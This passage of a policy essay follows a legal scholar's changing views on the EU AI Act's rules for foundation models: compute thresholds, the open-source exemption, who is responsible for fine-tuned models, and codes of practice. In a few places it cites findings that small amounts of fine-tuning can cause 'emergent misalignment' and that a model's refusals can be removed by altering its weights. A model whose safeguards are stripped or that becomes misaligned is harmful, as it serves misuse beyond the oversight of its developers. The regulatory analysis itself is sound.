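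However, the Bundestag committee had asked him whether generative AI needed a systemic risk analysis like the DSA's. He answered that risk assessment and management in the AI Act should stay tied to specific uses. His view of the costs changed as well. In May he had criticised Article 28b for its effect on competition, but in December he used a study of the costs of the same article to show that small developers could afford such rules.

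He does not explain the change in his December texts. One likely reason is that the testimony dealt mostly with hate speech and fake news, whereas in December he also stressed malware and terrorism. There may be no deployer to manage the risk when a model is misused in these latter ways, so his later view is better.

### Three thresholds

The negotiators considered thresholds between 10^21 and 10^26 FLOP for the upper tier. The Spanish government, which held the Council presidency, first proposed 10^26, the figure the United States had adopted in an executive order that October. The negotiators settled on 10^25. Hacker thought this was still too high and asked the Commission to lower it to 10^24 through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Act provides for this purpose.

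| Threshold | Origin | Models Hacker expected it to catch | Models above it in December 2023, according to The Future Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Spanish proposal | Probably none then in existence | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | December deal | GPT-4, perhaps Gemini and one or two others | 2 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Hacker's proposal | Also GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard | 10 |

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate which side of the compute threshold it falls on. The usual formula is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process corrects the model.

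Meta trained Llama 2 70B, which it released in July 2023, on 2 trillion tokens. The model has 70 billion parameters, so the estimate is:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B followed a year later, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

In one year Meta's largest model had gone from just below Hacker's threshold to almost four times the Act's.

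A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have missed Llama 2, which is awkward for Hacker because his December post named it as an open model that raised safety concerns. However, he also proposed a lower limit for open releases. The post begins with another difficult case, Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released days after the deal and which matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for any one token, so reaching 10^24 FLOP would have taken almost 13 trillion training tokens, more than six times as many as Llama 2 was trained on. It was therefore very probably below that threshold too. Hacker cited Mixtral as evidence that the Act's threshold was too high, but it is equally evidence against any fixed threshold.

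### Compute as a measure of risk

Hacker defended the compute threshold only as a stopgap. At the December briefing he said that researchers could not yet test reliably for dangerous capabilities, so the law needed a proxy, and that the situation might be quite different within a year. He therefore approved of letting providers rebut the presumption and letting the Commission classify models below the threshold. Wachter preferred to start from the risks, since a small model can also discriminate or spread misinformation on a large scale. Hacker agreed that the possible harm was what ultimately mattered.

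Hacker underestimated how fast training runs would grow. At the same briefing he said it was unclear whether any model would ever reach 10^26 FLOP. The research group Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed that mark in February 2025. Epoch's count of models above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold Hacker considered too high, rose from eight in August 2024 to more than 30 in June 2025 without any amendment to the threshold.

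Smaller models were improving at the same time. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicted that a compute threshold would "decay over time", because developers can get more out of a small model by training it on more and better data. A fixed threshold can therefore cover large models that are no longer among the best and miss small ones that can do what only large ones could do before.

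Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds a problem that hardly figured in the 2023 debate. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and they improve with more compute at that stage. Article 51 counts the compute "used for training", and Caputo thinks it would stretch these words quite far to include compute used to produce an answer. Caputo wrote when the gains from larger training runs seemed to be running out, but this objection does not depend on whether they were.

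The Commission can designate a model regardless of its compute, which in theory keeps the problem small. But the AI Office cannot examine every model, and Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The essay's proposed remedies are more transparency from developers and monitoring of other inputs, including data, new algorithms and the compute models use when answering.

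Hacker's threshold of 10^24 would cover some of the smaller models but would not account for reasoning at the time of use. It also fits poorly with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. GPT-3.5 was already behind GPT-4 when Hacker proposed to include it. He argued that such a model is dangerous in absolute terms, whereas the Act's standard is relative and rises with each new generation. The Commission can change the number by delegated act, but only lawmakers can change the definition, and so far neither has done so.

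## The final text: open-source models, modified models and his overall verdict

The 10^25 threshold also limits the Act's exemption for open-source models, which Hacker called "questionable" in December 2023. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers set in training, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model.

### The open-source exemption

Hacker reads the legal text as a general exemption, followed by several cases in which the Act applies after all. He used the article numbers of the draft. In the published Act, the cases are:

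- prohibited practices, such as social scoring (Article 5);
- high-risk systems (Article 6);
- systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must learn that they are dealing with AI (Article 50);
- the copyright policy and the summary of training content (Article 53(1)(c) and (d));
- models whose provider does not publish the weights, the architecture or the information on usage (Article 53(2));
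- models with systemic risk (Articles 53(2) and 55).

These cases leave little of the exemption. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) write in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, that for AI systems an open licence removed only the duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. For models, it removes the two documentation duties. Hacker first criticised a broader exemption than the one in the Act, because before he saw the legal text he had understood that open models would be exempt from all the minimum standards, including those on copyright.

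### Hacker's changing view of open release

In early 2023 Hacker feared that the Council draft would be too costly for open-source developers. By December he wanted to prohibit them from fully releasing their more capable models. He proposed that developers offer only hosted access to models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. The model would stay on the provider's servers and users would reach it over the internet, so the provider could monitor use and block people who misuse it.

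He justified the ban by arguing that users can easily remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, sometimes without meaning to. He called such models dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or criminal uses. In his post of 13 December, Hacker granted that open models counteract monopolies, but he wanted the ban to last at least until developers better understood how to build safety into the models themselves. He combined the ban with his demand that researchers have access to closed models.

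The numbers in this proposal are inconsistent. In the post, Hacker gave two examples of where the ban might start, 10^23 FLOP or performance equal to GPT-3.5, but he put GPT-3.5 at around 10^24. In his statement of 10 December, he also asked for minimum standards for open models from 10^24 FLOP, but a ban from 10^23 would have left no such models to regulate. The Commission now uses 10^23 FLOP as its indicative threshold for GPAI models, so a ban from that point would have covered almost every open GPAI model.

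In his January 2024 comments on the legal text, Hacker was more cautious. He wrote that one "may even consider" a restriction at 10^24 FLOP, and he cited Stanford research that had found limited evidence of added risk from open models. This was a larger retreat than it looks, because estimates suggest that Llama 2 and Mixtral, two of the releases that had prompted his call for a ban, would probably have stayed below the new threshold.

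One clear argument for a restriction is that nobody can undo an open release. If someone discovers a dangerous capability a month later, the Commission can order the provider to withdraw the model, but this does not delete the copies on other people's computers.

More recent research also supports Hacker's point about safeguards. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, published online in December 2025, Hacker and Holweg cite findings that even a little further training can cause "emergent misalignment", an unexpected and significant worsening of a model's behaviour. They add that people can disable a model's refusals by altering its weights, often with little compute. Although these findings show how easily a model's behaviour changes, they do not show how much an open model adds to what a criminal could do without it, a question on which the Stanford researchers found little evidence.

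Björn Ommer, whose group developed Stable Diffusion, raised two difficulties at the January briefing that Science Media Center transcribed, though he was not replying to Hacker's proposal. He said excluding research because of a model's size would have conflicted with the freedom of research in the German constitution. He also warned that high hurdles in Europe cannot prevent some of the harm, because developers build this technology all over the world. A European ban would do little to stop a criminal from obtaining a model published elsewhere.

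On this evidence, a ban starting at 10^23 FLOP is hard to defend, and Article 55 already offers a narrower approach. It requires providers of open models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a provider that assesses it seriously has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. But Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk, so Hacker's concern about smaller models remains.

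By 2025 he was treating open models mainly as something European companies need. Hacker, Kilian and Costas call them "crucial innovation infrastructure for smaller companies". They also want the Act's research exemption to cover publishing models for purely scientific purposes, since uploading a model to a platform such as Hugging Face might otherwise count as making it available on the market. They complain that providers document open models too poorly.

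### Who is responsible for a modified model

Most companies adapt an existing model instead of building one, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). The Act is unclear about when such a company becomes a provider with its own duties. Article 25 covers only changes to high-risk systems. Under Recital 109, a provider's duties after a modification should be limited to that modification, for example to adding the new training data to the documentation. But the recital does not specify whether a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider.

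Hacker and Holweg think that an organisation that modifies a model must sometimes count as a provider. They imagine one that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The original provider may know nothing about the fine-tuning, and a hateful chatbot is not a high-risk system. If the organisation were not a provider either, nobody would have to assess the new model's risks.

Hacker had wanted to protect ordinary companies from this result. In December 2023 he called for a presumption that those who only fine-tune a model are not subject to the GPAI rules. In January he added that the presumption should not apply if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's risk profile.

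The Commission chose a simpler test. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company generally becomes a provider if its modification uses at least a third of the compute used to train the original model. Very few modifications come close to that. For Llama 2 70B, a third is about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or further training on about 670 billion tokens by the usual formula. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents uses 0.005% of the original compute.

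Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rating its answers, could make the test matter more. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial phase may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1. A company that gave another developer's model the same proportion of further training would use about two thirds of the original compute, twice the Commission's limit.

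### Compute and consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, accept the one-third rule but consider it insufficient. They argue that compute is a poor measure of risk when a small change can have large effects, and that some changes involve no training. They also reject treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until full tests show otherwise, because smaller companies often lack the means to run them.

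They therefore combine the compute rule with "consequence scanning", a structured review of whom a change might affect and how. It is one of the engineering methods that rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A company becomes a provider if it exceeds the compute limit or if the scan reveals a major risk, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary. The company takes on the baseline duties if general risks increase, and the duties under Article 55 only if systemic risks increase.

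| Change to the model | Result according to Hacker and Holweg |
|---|---|
| New standing instructions (a system prompt) | Usually no new provider, unless they call for something like hate speech |
| Letting the model look up company documents | Usually no new provider, unless the sources are as sensitive as nuclear safety data |
| Light fine-tuning | Usually no new provider, unless the data are biased or otherwise risky |
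| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | New provider, unless tests show that the risks are unchanged |
| Disabling safeguards by altering the weights | New provider, even if it takes little compute |
| Distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one | An entirely new model with its own provider |

Like Hacker's earlier presumption, the test ties a company's status to risk, but it also requires the company to scan every change, including a new system prompt. Under the presumption, the company could have done nothing until someone raised a doubt.

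The scan also cannot do all that Hacker and Holweg expect of it. They rely on emergent misalignment to show that the compute rule is inadequate, but emergent misalignment is by definition unexpected. A company that reviews its training data and finds nothing objectionable may still end up with a misaligned model, and only tests of the finished model would reveal this. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that assessing a change in risk requires statistical testing. The scan is cheaper than such testing, but it mainly finds risks that a careful person could foresee.

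Some of their examples produce odd results. They would treat a company as a new provider if it fine-tuned a model on news reports and the model then falsely accused someone of a crime. They would not do so if a company's maintenance assistant looked up an outdated manual and a worker died as a result. They argue that the fault in the manual case lies in the surrounding system, not the model, and that tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, already gives the company a reason to choose the right manual. This is a sound reading of a chapter about models, but it means that the severity of the harm does not decide who becomes a provider.

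Hacker and Holweg also propose a middle way for future legislation, to replace what they present as a choice between all of a provider's duties and none. Companies that make substantial changes to a model would evaluate the risks before release, and the others would only scan and document. The existing choice is less stark than they suggest, since Recital 109 already limits the duties to the modification itself.

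Hacker and Holweg would use the same line to determine liability for damage. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want every new provider under the Act to count as a new manufacturer under the directive. To determine who is at fault for a harmful answer, they would run the same tests on the original and the modified model. If a car insurance chatbot discriminates against certain customers and the original model does not, the company that modified the model would be responsible.

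This method requires access to the original model. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model and run the comparison, an advantage of open release that Hacker did not mention when he proposed banning it.

### The verdict of January 2024

In his comments on the legal text, Hacker judged the Act "better to have it than not to have it", although too permissive on foundation models. At the January briefing he supported this view by citing, besides the minimum rules for models, the Act's provision for codes of practice and its inclusion of some limits on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition by the police.

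He also complained that the Act overlapped with existing rules on medical devices, banking and insurance, which he thought would create bureaucracy that harms innovation. He said the longer deadline for models already on the market favoured established companies, and that the rules on sustainability had almost disappeared, apart from a duty to provide information on a model's energy use.

When the moderator asked what mattered most, Hacker said lawmakers should concentrate on the few areas where AI can seriously harm society: biological and chemical terrorism and cybersecurity. Elsewhere, he wanted leaner rules and more trust in laws that govern outcomes regardless of the technology used, such as those on discrimination and liability. His criticisms that the Act is too permissive and too bureaucratic are consistent because they concern different risks.

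The leaner half of this plan depends on effective liability law, but the Commission later withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, a step that Hacker and Holweg call potentially "hasty and ill-conceived". The revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to prove a defect, but it covers only death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. Victims of discrimination or defamation have to rely largely on national law. Hacker and Holweg say that under national tort law, individuals sometimes cannot prove who along the chain was at fault.

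### Codes of practice

Hacker rejected self-regulation in December 2023, but around the same time he called the Act's codes of practice "an excellent development". The codes differ from self-regulation because the Act's duties bind a provider whether or not it follows a code. He welcomed the Commission's power to approve a code and make it generally valid throughout the EU.

Hacker expected codes of practice to draw on industry and expert knowledge, make vague terms workable, and give companies that follow them legal certainty. The code of July 2025 has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), predicted that the code's more concrete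 standards would lead companies to adopt safer practices.

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the work on the safety chapter of the code of practice. But Hacker and Holweg warn that large technology companies are overrepresented in the bodies drafting the technical standards meant to replace the code.

### The 2025 study and the simplification of the Act

Hacker returned to the model rules in the autumn of 2025, when the Commission was preparing to simplify the EU's digital laws. He wrote the legal part of the Bertelsmann study with Robert Kilian. Jana Costas was responsible for the empirical part, which draws on a workshop and 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups. The German AI Association, which had opposed Hacker on self-regulation in 2023, supported the study. The study treats simplification as making the rules clearer and removing overlaps, not as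 deregulation.

The interviews brought out a problem with open models. Companies that build high-risk systems must document them, but providers of open models do not have to supply the information this requires. In the white paper of October 2025 that preceded the study, a small legal technology firm says of open models that it has "no real insight into how they were trained". Hacker, Kilian and Costas would therefore limit the exemption in Article 53(2) to small and medium-sized providers. Large companies that release open models would have to disclose the compute and energy used for training and give downstream companies the same information as providers of closed models do.

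This change is modest and well targeted. A company such as Meta can afford the paperwork, and the information matters most to the smaller firms that build on its models. A large company might stop publishing its models in response, but documentation costs little compared with training.

The study makes four further proposals for GPAI models:

- **Definition:** the Act should define open source once, in Article 3, because Articles 2(12) and 53(2) describe it differently.
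- **Modified models:** an "Article 25 for GPAI" should settle who becomes a provider, using the one-third rule and consequence scanning, since the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts.
- **Cooperation:** providers whose models end up in high-risk systems should have to supply technical documentation and reasonable access for testing, unless they prohibit such uses.
- **Repository:** providers could deposit the original versions of their models voluntarily. If they did not, and a modified version caused harm, courts would presume that the original was defective until its provider proved otherwise.

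The duty to cooperate revives the third layer of Hacker's 2023 proposal. The Parliament's text contained a version of it, which disappeared when lawmakers moved the model rules into a separate chapter. The Act now requires companies to agree in writing on the information and access that a supplier will provide. Hacker, Kilian and Costas argue that a small company has little power in such negotiations and could enforce the agreement only through a private lawsuit. They somewhat overstate the gap, because Article 53 already requires providers of closed models to give information to the companies that build on them, but it does not entitle those companies to test the original model.

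Joining the repository would be voluntary mostly in name, since a provider that stayed out would face the presumption in court. The presumption would mainly put pressure on closed providers, because the weights of open models are already public.

The study recommends splitting the code of practice into three separate codes, one for each chapter. The transparency rules may soon settle, while the safety rules will need frequent revision as models and threats change. It also recommends that the Commission tell providers that following the code helps them win customers, who increasingly ask for evidence of compliance before they buy.

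The Commission presented its own proposal for simplification in November 2025. An industry group complained that it had missed the chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic risk, Euronews (2025) reported, while the European consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation for the benefit of large technology companies. Hacker had wanted to lower the threshold. In their paper, he and Holweg instead propose reading the law so that more models stay in the upper tier. They would compare models with the most advanced ones of August 2024, or with another fairly stable level, instead of a standard that rises with each generation. GPT-4 would then not leave the tier merely because a better model had appeared. This makes sense for safety, but as ordinary models overtake those of 2024, the upper tier would eventually include much of the market.

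The amendment that took effect in July 2026 followed the study's general direction on industrial products. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a clear shift of industrial AI towards each sector's safety rules, which Hacker and Kilian had favoured for high-risk products. The amendment did not change the open-source exemption. The EU may return to these questions, because the Commission plans a wider review of its digital laws as the next step in simplification, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The consultation for that review closed in March 2026.
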